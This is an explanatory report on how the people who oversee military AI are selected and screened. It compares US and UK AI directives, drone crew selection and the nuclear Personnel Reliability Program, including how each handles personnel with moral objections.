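# Screening the people who oversee military AI for reliability

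## Who oversees military AI and how they are chosen now

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) in weapons that find their own targets, in software that proposes targets for people to strike, and in headquarters planning tools. Most of these systems have a person whose job is to supervise them or authorise what they do. The word *overseer* covers all such people, from a general who signs a strike list to a corporal who watches a screen and can press a stop button.

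When critics ask who is responsible for a machine's mistakes, governments usually point to the human overseer. In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, a US defence official says that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool, not the software. If so, it matters who that operator is and how anyone knows that he or she can do the job.

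*Reliability screening* means checking, before and during a posting, whether a person is fit for a particular dangerous duty. The US Department of Defense has for decades screened people with nuclear weapons duties this way, through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Whether to do the same for AI overseers is unsettled. People disagree most about candidates with a *stated moral objection*, meaning those who declare, before refusing any order, that they would not carry out some or all uses of a weapon. Some people would exclude these candidates from the post, some would move them to different work without penalty, and others would value them for their readiness to refuse. Still others think the argument distracts from badly designed systems.

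### Three posts

People oversaw autonomous weapons before modern AI existed. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that in its automatic mode detects an incoming missile, classes it as a threat and fires within seconds. A sailor in the ship's operations room can order the gun to hold fire. Phalanx follows fixed rules rather than rules learned from data. This fits a defence official's remark, quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), that not every autonomous weapon will contain AI, though AI will probably play a growing part.

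The operator of a drone that recognises vehicles with a trained neural network has the same formal job as the operator of the gun, but the work is harder. The overall activity of an autonomous system may be predictable while its individual actions are not, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's rulebook on the subject, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The operator therefore has to watch for errors that nobody could describe in advance.

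Targeting software creates a different post, an officer who approves or rejects the targets it proposes. According to NOTUS, American troops could use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to search masses of data for likely targets during the 2026 war with Iran. One such model, Anthropic's Claude, reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Public accounts do not say how many officers shared the approvals. If ten had worked in parallel round the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per attack, and planners had presumably reviewed some of the targets before the war began. The attack rate gives an idea of the workload but doesn't prove that officers rushed their decisions.

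Other overseers are staff members who use AI in command systems and never handle a weapon. The UK Ministry of Defence says these tools typically develop courses of action, allocate tasks between crewed and uncrewed forces, or plan logistics. For example, a captain at a divisional headquarters might ask such a tool for ways of moving fuel to a forward brigade, and pass on the option that runs through a crowded town. The ministry warns that errors in these systems may be subtler because they have no immediate physical effect. A believable but false answer from a language model can lead people into poor decisions. Staff jobs like the captain's are likely to become common. In a Bloomberg News report that the Indian broadcaster NDTV republished in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, discussed plans for a network of AI agents that would give commanders information faster.

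### In the loop, on the loop, and two ways of being wrong

A human is *in the loop* if the system acts only after a person approves, and *on the loop* if it acts unless a person stops it. The officer with a list of proposed targets is normally in the loop, while the sailor beside a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop. The captain with the fuel plan is formally in the loop because nobody moves until a human gives the order, but the software has already selected which options the captain sees.

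Officials use these words loosely. Before the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy and that the directive did not require a human in the loop. Yet the official who spoke to NOTUS in 2026 claimed that under the same directive a human operator had always been in the loop. The standard in force asks only for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a weapon with a person on the loop can meet it. Even the phrase "autonomous weapons" has no agreed meaning, as Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need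 an Overhaul*.

An overseer can make a *wrongful approval*, which lets through an action that should have been stopped, or a *wrongful veto*, which stops one that should have gone ahead. Early in the Iran war, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in the city of Minab, beside a naval base. According to NOTUS, the military had labelled the school a military facility based on reportedly outdated data. NDTV gives an estimate of 120 children killed. If an officer saw that target on a screen and let it through, this was a very grave wrongful approval, but public accounts do not establish what any approver saw or whether software proposed the target. A sailor would make a wrongful veto by mistaking an incoming missile for a friendly aircraft and holding the gun's fire until the missile hit the ship.

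If the overseer does nothing, a weapon with a human in the loop does not fire, while one with a human on the loop does. The same human weakness can therefore have different effects in the two posts. An officer in the loop who has scruples about an attack can block it by withholding approval, but an operator on the loop who has the same scruples and freezes or walks away from the console leaves the weapon running. Inattention likewise stalls a system that waits for approval but lets a supervised one carry on, mistakes included. A screening rule that suits one post may suit the other badly, so anyone who proposes a rule has to specify which post it is for.

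The United States is moving from military AI with a human "in the loop" towards AI with a human "on the loop", who monitors actions rather than initiating them. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to fire at. The doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and outsiders know it through Bloomberg's reading of the text, as republished by NDTV. A new chapter on the future describes a move from present "human in the loop" systems to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may force the services to adopt completely autonomous systems.

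The same chapter warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. Commanders keep responsibility for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. The two accounts are compatible if the chapter describes a future and the official describes the present. In that future, far more overseers would monitor the AI than approve its actions, and Bloomberg's account does not cover how the services would pick the monitors.

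### What a security clearance does and does not settle

Nearly every overseer of targeting software will already hold a *security clearance*, which is required to work on classified networks such as the Pentagon's, to which Anthropic supplied its models. A clearance establishes only that a person may have access to secrets. In the United States, the applicant fills in a long questionnaire on residence, relatives, debts, drugs, arrests and foreign contacts. Investigators check the answers, and adjudicators weigh the result against thirteen guidelines, which include allegiance, foreign influence, financial trouble, alcohol, criminal conduct and psychological conditions.

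Until a few years ago, after clearing someone, the government usually waited five or ten years before investigating them again. The Defense Department has since moved its cleared workforce to *continuous vetting*, in which computers search criminal, financial and other records for as long as a person holds a clearance and send any alert to a human reviewer. The department can now learn of an arrest or a bankruptcy within days.

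Reliability screening uses many of the same facts as a security clearance investigation, but to judge whether a person will perform a particular duty properly. Someone can pass one and fail the other. An analyst with close family in a hostile country may be denied a clearance yet have the patience and scepticism needed to review proposed targets. A captain with a spotless record may keep every secret but approve whatever the machine proposes, or be too timid to press a stop button while a colonel is watching. Records of arrests and debts will not reveal either trait. The thirteen guidelines for granting clearances also do not cover moral objections to a weapon, so someone who would never approve an AI-proposed strike can still hold a top-secret clearance.

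### Four things a person may say

People who argue about "objectors" often have different individuals in mind. Four statements deserve separate treatment, because they predict different behaviour at the console.

**"I object to all war."** A sergeant in an air-defence battery, trained to supervise an autonomous interceptor, comes to believe that killing is always wrong. She would refuse a rifle too, so her objection is not specific to AI. Of the four statements, this is the only one for which American forces have a settled status. They recognise people who sincerely object to war in any form as conscientious objectors, and either discharge them or give them noncombatant duties.

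A drone crew member with years of experience in strikes may refuse to supervise a weapon that selects its own targets. This is a *selective objection*, one to a particular war, weapon or use. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also objects to such weapons on moral grounds, calling them "morally repugnant", and wants states to ban them. Other objections are about reliability. NDTV reports that Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon partly because the company held that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. Better test results could change that opinion, but they would not change a moral objection to machines that choose whom to kill. A commander can tell which objection he is hearing by asking whether the crew member would still object if the weapon made fewer mistakes than a human crew.

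**"I object to this use of it."** A targeting officer readily approves software-proposed strikes on radar sites and missile launchers, but announces that she will not approve strikes on men whom the software has picked out from their telephone habits and located at home with their families. This too is selective objection, but it is much narrower, and her commander knows fairly exactly which strikes she will veto. Her announcement does not settle whether those vetoes would be wrongful, which depends on the facts of the strikes and on the law.

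**"I will not act without assurance that the order is lawful."** An officer has a queue of proposed targets and a superior who wants them cleared by noon. He asks how old the imagery is and who confirmed it. He will approve the targets once he gets a decent answer, and he has no objection to the weapon or its use. American military law presumes that an order is lawful, but it does not protect a soldier who obeys an order that any ordinary person would know is illegal. The officer's question concerns an order that might be illegal but is not obviously so.

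The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be difficult or impossible to explain in human terms how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision, and relies instead on testing, which shows how well the system performs overall. Nobody may be able to tell an officer why the software chose a particular building, but asking for the date and origin of the data is an ordinary request. On the reported facts, the age of the data was the right thing to ask about in the Minab case. The ministry recommends that where AI "advises" an operator, somebody should identify alternative sources of information and their provenance.

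A form with a single box for "any moral objection to these duties" would group all four of these people together. The sergeant would be useless in the post and probably wants to leave it, but the man with the queue of targets might be the best overseer there. All four have also only made statements, and whether a person has declared an objection may not predict whether they will comply or refuse on duty.

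### What the Pentagon asks of commanders and operators

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised on 25 January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which Human Rights Watch (2023) says include remotely operated armed drones. A planning tool at headquarters is not a weapon, so the directive does not cover the captain with the fuel plan.

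According to Garamone's summary, the directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The services must provide and periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. Designers must give trained operators an interface they can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

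These standards cover conduct and knowledge. They don't require tests of temperament, health, steadiness or conscience, or any monitoring of operators after training. The department examines the weapons much more closely than the operators, who need a training course. Any part of the department that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must take it through a senior review, which CSIS calls "incredibly rigorous", unless an exemption applies. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the review works in practice, since a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a trade publication, that the Pentagon could not comment on the process for any particular weapon.

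A new version of Directive 3000.09 should exist by now. President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The update was to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

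It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. As of early December 2026, neither a revised text nor an announcement of one appears to be public. October and December press coverage of the Pentagon's autonomy plans mentions neither, but this is weak evidence because those articles had other subjects. The department may be late, or it may equally have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine in April. Either way, nobody outside government can yet know what a 2026 directive requires of operators, so the 2023 wording is the best available guide.

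The memorandum's provisions on people mainly concern training. It orders a national-security AI curriculum within 120 days, so that staff can use AI systems in accordance with guidance and keep up with the systems' capabilities. It leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for legal obligations at every level. It defines "reliability" as a property of machines, the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. The phrase "personnel vetting" appears once, in a clause on partnerships to protect American AI technology, as one of several kinds of help that agencies and private companies might exchange. That clause addresses theft from AI developers and does not apply to the soldiers who use the finished product.

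According to NOTUS, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless the process incorporates appropriate levels of human judgment, but the bill does not define such judgment. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of its provisions, argued that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". If she is right, someone must make sure that the people operating these systems have a conscience and feel free to act on it, which the provisions reported so far do not address.

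The Pentagon also has little spare capacity to write such rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were each building a different AI weapon or tool, out of more than 300 such projects in the department. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten had identified risks in using their project in operations, four said its requirements did not align with the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring it after deployment. Ten officials are too few to generalise from, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the auditors examined tools rather than the people who oversee them. Stronger evidence comes from staffing. The division that helps to teach the tenets had authority to hire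 ten people in 2023 and had filled three of those posts by February 2026.

### How the US Air Force selects drone crews

Drone crews are the closest thing the military has to a group of overseers selected with some care. The US Air Force has had a separate career field for drone pilots for well over a decade. Enlisted sensor operators work beside the pilots, running the cameras and guiding the laser onto the target. Pilot candidates take the officer aptitude test and a computer-based test of coordination and multitasking, and must pass a medical examination. Some physical standards are easier than those for fighter pilots because drone pilots work from the ground. Psychological screening adds tests of cognitive ability and personality, and a psychologist can follow up with an interview.

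Selectors look for drone crew members who can concentrate through long, mostly uneventful shifts, keep several streams of information in mind, stay composed and work well in a crew. After selection, flight surgeons can take a crew member off duty for medical reasons. At Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where many drone crews are based, the Air Force has placed psychologists and chaplains with security clearances in the units so that crews can talk to them about what they have seen.

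All this makes drone crew selection more thorough than a clearance and a training course, but it is an imperfect fit for AI oversight. A drone pilot flies the aircraft and a human decides what to strike, so the tests were not designed to measure whether someone would notice that software had proposed the wrong building. Noticing that requires a willingness to disagree with a machine that is usually right, and a candidate could be calm, quick and attentive without having it. The selection process also covers only crews of large aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper, while the targeting officer and the staff captain get their posts through ordinary assignments.

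### What Britain requires of its people

The British rules are in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936. The UK Ministry of Defence issued the current version of its first part in November 2024. It is broader than the American directive, covering nearly all AI in British defence, from autonomous vehicles to human-resources software, and binding everyone from researchers to end users of any rank. It uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, a distinction that matters in its passages on people.

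The ministry is firmest about competence. Each major defence organisation has a nominated person responsible for ensuring that all staff who work with AI are suitably qualified and experienced, both for their role and for the kind of AI involved. Besides learning the controls, users need to understand the system's behaviour and limits well enough to "calibrate their trust" in it under different conditions. The ministry considers it essential that they practise on unusual cases that put the human and the machine under stress together. This is close to describing the skill that people who approve targets need, which is to believe the software about as often as is warranted. The ministry treats that skill as something to teach, and the passage includes no test to find out who has it.

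Other provisions cover the overseer's working environment. Organisations must create a culture in which people of any rank or grade feel safe discussing possible problems with an AI system. If an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, including ethical ones, they must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The ministry also holds that the operator is not solely responsible for an AI system's behaviour, and the chain of governance must include a named person responsible for each factor that contributes to the outcome, such as the correctness of training data.

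This culture rule is the most relevant one to the dispute about objectors. An officer who asks how old the data are, or who reports that a tool keeps proposing schools as targets, is doing what the ministry wants. The position of someone who declares in advance that they will not approve a certain kind of strike is less clear. The rule protects discussion of a system's problems. It does not give anyone a right to decline a duty, or give a commander a reason to remove someone for speaking up.

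Project teams should also identify how AI changes the "knowledge, skills, experience and other characteristics" that a role demands, and plan for it. "Other characteristics" could cover temperament or moral outlook. A British official who wanted to introduce reliability screening could probably start from that phrase, but it appears in a recommendation, and the ministry does not define it. The ministry promised to review the publication at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026.

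### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The planned headquarters for robotic forces would be the obvious American body to write selection rules for AI overseers. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and set up a small team called Project Agincourt to create it by 1 October 2027. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, his founding memorandum instructs the team to recommend investments, prototype a new way of buying equipment and coordinate with the services on manpower and force structure.

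Manpower planning settles how many people the command needs and in which trades, but little has been published about how to judge an individual. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports on a 19 October letter about acquisition, in which the project's leaders promise to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They have so far published no comparable plan for screening operators.

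The most promising place for a rule about reliability or objectors is in the career fields for robotics, because the American services normally use career fields to set the requirements for a job, such as minimum test scores, medical profile and clearance level. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a one-page memo of 30 November that sets a 4 December deadline for directing the services on "career fields and ratings" for robotics (a rating is the US Navy's term for an enlisted occupation). The army had already ordered an expansion of its own robotics career fields on 1 October, and a Senate proposal for a similar command would give that command dedicated career fields. Vincent reported two days before the deadline and mentions no rule about reliability or objectors. The content of the direction, if it has been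 sent, is not public.

### No published reliability programme for AI overseers

As of early December 2026, the public documents of the United States and the United Kingdom show no reliability programme written specifically for AI overseers. Some overseers are screened for reliability for another reason. For example, an officer who used an AI tool in a nuclear weapons duty would come under the PRP because of that duty, whether or not it involved AI. For other overseers, the checks are training, a clearance if their work is secret, and, in some trades, a medical and psychological examination on entry.

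This finding covers only what governments have published, and it does not extend to China, Russia, Israel or other states. A programme could exist out of public view. The June memorandum called for a classified annex. The Pentagon has kept its targeting doctrine off the public record, and may have done the same with a new Directive 3000.09. The British ministry has replaced references to its internal policies with a placeholder throughout the public edition of JSP 936. Individual units can also set their own conditions for who sits at a console without disclosing them. A local rule or a few lines in a classified annex would be easy to miss, although a large programme with its own forms, doctors and appeals would be difficult to hide because thousands of people would have passed through it.

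For most posts, the immediate commander judges whether an overseer is steady enough, sceptical enough or too unwilling to do the work. The commander bases this on the overseer's clearance status, training record and personal acquaintance, and has no common standard for what to do when a subordinate objects to the work.

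## How nuclear crews are screened

Nuclear crews, unlike AI overseers, have a common standard to meet. It serves two conflicting aims. Nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a valid order, and crews must be able to use one whenever a valid order arrives. Writers on nuclear command call this the *always/never* problem. A coded lock keeps a rogue captain from firing a missile, but it also stops a loyal one who hasn't received the code. A crew member might undermine either aim, by damaging or launching a weapon on his own initiative, or by being drunk, ill or unwilling when the order comes.

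In the late 1950s the United States was sending thousands of nuclear weapons to bomber bases, missile sites and allied countries, where fairly junior people handled them. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that then worked mainly for the Air Force, studied how a disturbed or malicious person might set off one of these weapons. They recommended locks on the weapons and closer screening of the people who handled them. The Defense Department began introducing both in the early 1960s, and the screening became the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP).

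The current rules are in Manual 5210.42, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015). The Department of the Air Force reprints them with its own additions in *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The people these rules cover mostly carry out orders. A missile officer checks that a launch order is authentic and then acts on it, whereas an officer who reviews AI-proposed targets has to judge whether each proposal is right.

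### From assignment to certification

Suppose the Air Force assigns a lieutenant fresh from a university officer-training course to a Minuteman III missile squadron. Her screening begins at her training unit, where the commander has to check her against the programme's standards within 60 days of the notice of assignment. The Department of the Air Force calls this step administrative qualification. The unit then keeps monitoring her until she reports to the missile base.

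At the base, her *certifying official*, normally the squadron commander, makes the decision. He has been through the same screening, under a more senior *reviewing official*. He starts with her security clearance. A missile crew post requires eligibility for Top Secret information, and her background investigation or security questionnaire must be less than about five years old. He can read the results of the investigation if he thinks it appropriate.

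Because she has never held a nuclear post, medical staff then read her health records in full, including dental records. Only a *competent medical authority*, a clinician with special training for the programme, decides which medical facts might affect her reliability. The clinician passes these to the commander, and may describe a condition in general terms to protect her privacy but can't leave out anything relevant. If the records are inadequate, the clinician examines her, and brings in a mental health specialist if there is reason to. The manual doesn't require a psychological test for every candidate.

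The commander personally reads the candidate's personnel file in detail, along with other official records and any local information about her conduct. He must also interview her in person, separately from the usual briefing for newcomers. He explains the standards and tells her that she must report on herself and that her peers will report on her. The manual doesn't list questions to ask, so one commander might ask whether she could turn the launch key and another might not.

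She also takes a drug test, which under the Air Force's 2024 rules must fall within 30 duty days before or after her first certification. The Department of the Navy (2025) requires the test in the 120 days before certification, following an October 2024 Pentagon memorandum that may also have changed the Air Force's window. The lieutenant must also show the potential to become technically proficient.

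The commander weighs what he has learned under nine headings: personal conduct, mental and personality disorders, money, crime, drugs, alcohol, sexual harassment, security violations and misuse of computers. For each, the Department of Defense lists warning signs and facts that may excuse them. Unpaid debts, for instance, count less against a candidate if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency. The commander must reject a candidate for some findings, such as drug trafficking or any past use of a drug that could cause flashbacks. Otherwise he makes "an overall common sense judgment" about the candidate, and he alone is accountable for it. Lower headquarters may set procedures but may not add requirements. If the commander is satisfied, he signs a form and the lieutenant can go on duty.

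### Evaluation after certification

From then on the lieutenant is under *continuing evaluation*. The commander has to observe her behaviour and performance, on and off duty, on a "frequent and consistent basis". She must agree to let him and the medical staff see her medical, police, employment and credit records.

Much of the information is supposed to come from the lieutenant herself. Under the Department of the Air Force rules, she must report anything that could affect her reliability, including treatment from a civilian doctor or a therapist on a video call. Before any treatment, she must tell the medical staff that she is in the programme. If a doctor prescribes a sedative or another drug that might cloud her decisions, the commander has to know before she performs nuclear duties again. She must also report colleagues whose behaviour worries her, and failing to do so may count against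 her own reliability.

These duties depend on people volunteering facts that could get them removed from their posts. The department has made one concession to this problem by letting victims of sexual assault keep the assault confidential. If the clinician thinks a victim's work may suffer, the clinician recommends suspension to the commander without disclosing the assault.

Colonel Zannis Pappas, who managed the nuclear operations career field, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked* that everyone on a nuclear base takes part in the monitoring, from commanders and medical staff to a member's peers. An internal Air Force assessment found that in 2012 the programme covered 12,000 airmen and took nearly 38,000 hours of work at base level. The Air Force rewrote its manual partly to remove requirements that bases had added.

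If the lieutenant spends more than 60 days on leave or deployment where nobody can evaluate her, staff review her records for that period and her commander interviews her again before she returns to nuclear duty.

The department also requires a new background investigation every five years. The Air Force now meets this requirement by enrolling people in continuous vetting, like other clearance holders, and collecting a new security questionnaire every five years.

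According to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), everyone in the programme is subject to drug testing, but only people in designated *nuclear command and control* (NC2) posts are also subject to random polygraph examinations. NC2 means the people, codes, equipment and communications used to send nuclear orders and let crews confirm that they are genuine. The examiners ask about matters such as spying, sabotage and secret foreign contacts. The polygraph's accuracy is disputed, and the examinations aren't meant to assess a person's moral views.

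### Suspension, removal and return

If the commander comes to doubt the lieutenant, he can suspend her, which takes her off nuclear duty without starting formal removal. Others may recommend a suspension, but only he can decide on it, and he has to tell her and her supervisor why. A suspension lasts up to three months, and he can extend it three months at a time, up to a year in total. In the Air Force, he must return her to duty or complete her removal by the end of that year. Suspected suicidal behaviour leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete, and an alcohol-related incident leads to at least a suspension.

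Formal removal is called *decertification*. Once the commander decides that the lieutenant no longer meets the standard, he has 15 working days to give her the reasons in writing and tell her that the reviewing official will examine the case. The reviewing official can ask the commander, the clinician or the lieutenant for more information. After the review, the official has 15 working days to tell her and the commander his conclusion. If he approves the removal, it goes on her permanent record. If he disapproves, the Air Force destroys the case file.

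The manual requires the services to ensure due process, but its procedures do not include a hearing before anyone outside the chain of command. Both officials who decide the case are responsible for nuclear operations, and one is the crew member's own commander.

A decertified person can return if the reason for the removal no longer exists. Reinstatement requires a written request with a justification, approval at the top of the service or agency, and a complete new screening. Someone who lost certification because of alcohol use disorder must first finish intensive treatment and a year of aftercare, and get a favourable prognosis. In the Air Force, people can also request reconsideration themselves, through the commander and the reviewing official, who attach their recommendations.

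The department has long said that removal is not a punishment. A Department of Defense (1993) directive describes it as "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action", and the department's *DoDI 5210.42* (2012) repeats the rule. The Air Force still publishes the rule and adds that commanders should not use the programme as a "quality control tool" to remove people merely to avoid risk. Someone who fails the screening may be suitable for other duties, but a missile officer who can't work with missiles still needs a new line of work.

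### Critical posts, controlled posts and the two-person rule

The Department of Defense grades nuclear posts by what their holders could do. A post is *critical* if its holder could directly or indirectly cause the use of a weapon, controls codes or release messages, or has both access to a weapon and enough technical knowledge to tamper with it undetected. This group includes bomber pilots, missile crews and the people who handle authentication codes. A post is *controlled* if its holder has access to a weapon but lacks that knowledge, like a crane operator who moves warheads, or if its holder guards weapons or controls entry to them. Critical posts require Top Secret eligibility, while controlled posts require only Secret. Unit members who never get near a weapon, such as clerks and cooks, need no certification.

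Senior officers are not exempt. Air Force generals who serve as airborne emergency action officers, ready to direct a missile launch from an aircraft, need certification at the critical level. The programme does not cover the president, who alone can order a nuclear attack.

These rules define "access" narrowly. A visitor doesn't count as having access while a certified person who could spot a wrong move is watching. Close observation can therefore replace screening for people who only need to be near a weapon briefly.

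Under the *two-person rule*, even certified people may not be alone with a nuclear weapon or its most sensitive components. At least two authorised people must be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. Minuteman officers serve in pairs in underground launch centres, and both must act together to send a launch command. A launch normally also requires a matching command from a second crew elsewhere.

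The two-person rule is a safeguard in case screening fails. It protects the weapon if one partner is unreliable, but not if both are. Presumably for this reason, the department bars two people from forming a team if both hold only *interim certification*, a temporary approval for someone whose background investigation is unfinished. People with interim certification carry specially marked entry passes so guards can identify them. The Air Force has gone further and abolished interim certification for controlled posts.

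Requiring two officers makes an unauthorised launch harder, but it also lets either officer block an authorised launch from their launch centre. The Air Force accepts this because it has spare crews, and other launch centres in the squadron can fire the same missiles. Although missile crews are in the loop, one officer's refusal would not normally stop an attack.

Two entries in the department's table of posts come close to AI oversight. One covers "primary, alternate, or remote operators of lethal denial systems" that protect nuclear weapons, and rates them as controlled. The manual does not define these systems, but the name suggests weapons that kill intruders before they can reach a warhead. Supervising such a weapon remotely is much like the job of some AI overseers, although the manual does not indicate that the systems choose targets themselves. The Department of the Air Force screens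 the operators in its security forces under a sister programme called Arming and Use of Force, which it describes as functionally the same in its essential elements but administratively different.

The other entry covers people who could impair "near-single-point-failure elements" of NC2, meaning parts with so little backup that one fault could nearly disable the system. These posts are critical. Because the entry is defined by the consequences of a failure, whatever the technology, a technician who maintained an AI tool at such a point would presumably already need certification.

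### What counts as a positive attitude

Everyone in the programme must meet four criteria. They must be "dependable, mentally alert, and technically proficient". They must adapt to changes at work, including emergencies. They must be socially well adjusted and emotionally stable, with integrity, sound judgment and allegiance to the United States. They must also have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

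The last of these concerns a person's view of the work, and the Department of Defense doesn't define it. The policy instruction that governs the manual contains a similar phrase. Its 2017 version, which Wellerstein and Kelly (2018) summarise for a public archive in *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, also requires a positive attitude toward duty with command systems and nuclear material.

On a loose reading, an officer meets the positive-attitude criterion if she keeps up her training and takes inspections seriously. A stricter commander might require that she be willing to launch on a valid order, and a very strict one that she approve of nuclear weapons. The manual's only other mention of a positive attitude supports a less demanding reading. It allows a commander dealing with people who have broken security rules to consider their positive attitude "toward the discharge of PRP responsibilities",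 which is about how they do their jobs. An officer who dislikes nuclear weapons could probably pass, but one who declares that she would never turn the key probably could not, because launching missiles is her job.

The manual also lists "poor attitude or lack of motivation" as a warning sign, oddly under emotional, mental and personality disorders. The mitigating facts under that heading suit illness and grief, such as a clinician's report that a disorder is under control or a family crisis that has passed. If a healthy officer objects after thinking carefully about what her missiles would do, and her commander treats the objection as a poor attitude, he will find almost nothing on the list that counts in her favor.

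"Loss of confidence" by the certifying official gives him even more latitude. The manual lists it among the things he should consider under personal conduct and among the six grounds for mandatory removal. A commander who no longer trusts an officer's reliability must therefore remove her, and the manual sets almost no limits on why he may lose that trust. The reviewing official has to agree, which is a real check on a commander acting out of spite. It is a weaker check on one who sincerely believes that moral doubts make a person unreliable, because the reviewing official can cite no rule against that belief. The department forbids commanders to count sexual orientation against anyone, but it gives no similar protection to religious or moral belief.

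Neither the department's manual nor the Air Force version has a rule on conscience, so an officer who states a moral objection need not be removed but has no right to stay. The general military rules on conscientious objection still apply, but they don't cover selective objectors, such as an officer who would launch in retaliation but never first. Her commander could remove her for her attitude or because he has lost confidence in her, or he could keep her because she does excellent work. He has the same discretion over an officer who only asks how she would know that an order was lawful. In the 1970s the Air Force took a trainee off its missile course after he asked how he could be sure that a launch order came from a sane president. An officer who hides her doubts also takes a risk, since lack of candour is another warning sign.

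Finding out how often commanders use this freedom would be difficult. The Department of the Air Force has a code for removals due to "Attitude or Lack of Motivation", but when several causes apply, staff record the one that ranks highest in a fixed order, and loss of confidence ranks above attitude. The department's recommended form for annual reports lists nine categories of reasons, and attitude is not among them. An officer who lost her post over a moral objection would most likely appear in the totals under personal conduct or mental disorder.

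The criteria have not changed since 2022. The official index, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* (the Department of Defense now also uses that name), has entries up to July 2026 and lists the manual's latest revision as Change 4 of 9 May 2022, which was purely administrative. Later revisions to the Air Force and Navy rules deal mainly with drug tests, clearances and paperwork. In December 2024 the department also reissued a separate instruction on nuclear *surety*, its term for keeping the weapons safe, secure and under control. According to the department's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the aim was to integrate the management of surety risks with cybersecurity.

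### The Energy Department's programme

The US Department of Energy, which builds and maintains the warheads, screens its own workforce through the Human Reliability Program. The program's rules, in federal regulation 10 CFR Part 712, apply to people who work with nuclear explosives or significant quantities of weapons-grade material, or who hold certain other sensitive posts.

Energy Department workers have to requalify every year. Each time, a supervisor reviews their conduct, medical staff assess them, a manager evaluates the results and security officials check their files. The medical assessment includes a psychological evaluation, with written psychological tests at the start and every three years after. Workers also face random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. Much of this is more demanding than the PRP, which requires a mental health consultation only when something in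 a person's history calls for one.

The Energy Department is more lenient than the PRP about past drug use. It excludes people who have taken a hallucinogen in the previous five years or have had flashbacks from earlier use, while the PRP excludes anyone who has ever taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. The department also gives more protection to workers who lose their certification, by letting them ask for a hearing before an administrative judge who is not their boss.

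The regulation describes behaviour that supervisors should watch for, such as hostility towards colleagues, failure to follow work instructions or marked changes in mood. It has no equivalent of the "positive attitude" criterion. Energy Department workers never have to launch weapons, so their programme mainly aims to prevent theft, sabotage and accidents. An engineer with private doubts about deterrence can still assemble a warhead safely. A government can therefore run a strict reliability programme without asking how people feel about the weapons, at least where the job doesn't require them to be willing to fire.

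### Allies and other nuclear states

Several NATO countries train their own pilots to deliver American nuclear bombs in wartime. The Department of Defense manual requires a senior Pentagon official to ensure that any such country whose personnel have access to the weapons runs a national programme equivalent to the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The allies do not have access to American nuclear command and control (NC2) systems. Their rules are generally not public, so outsiders can't tell whether their programmes require a positive attitude, as the PRP does, or how a Dutch or Italian commander would treat a pilot with moral objections.

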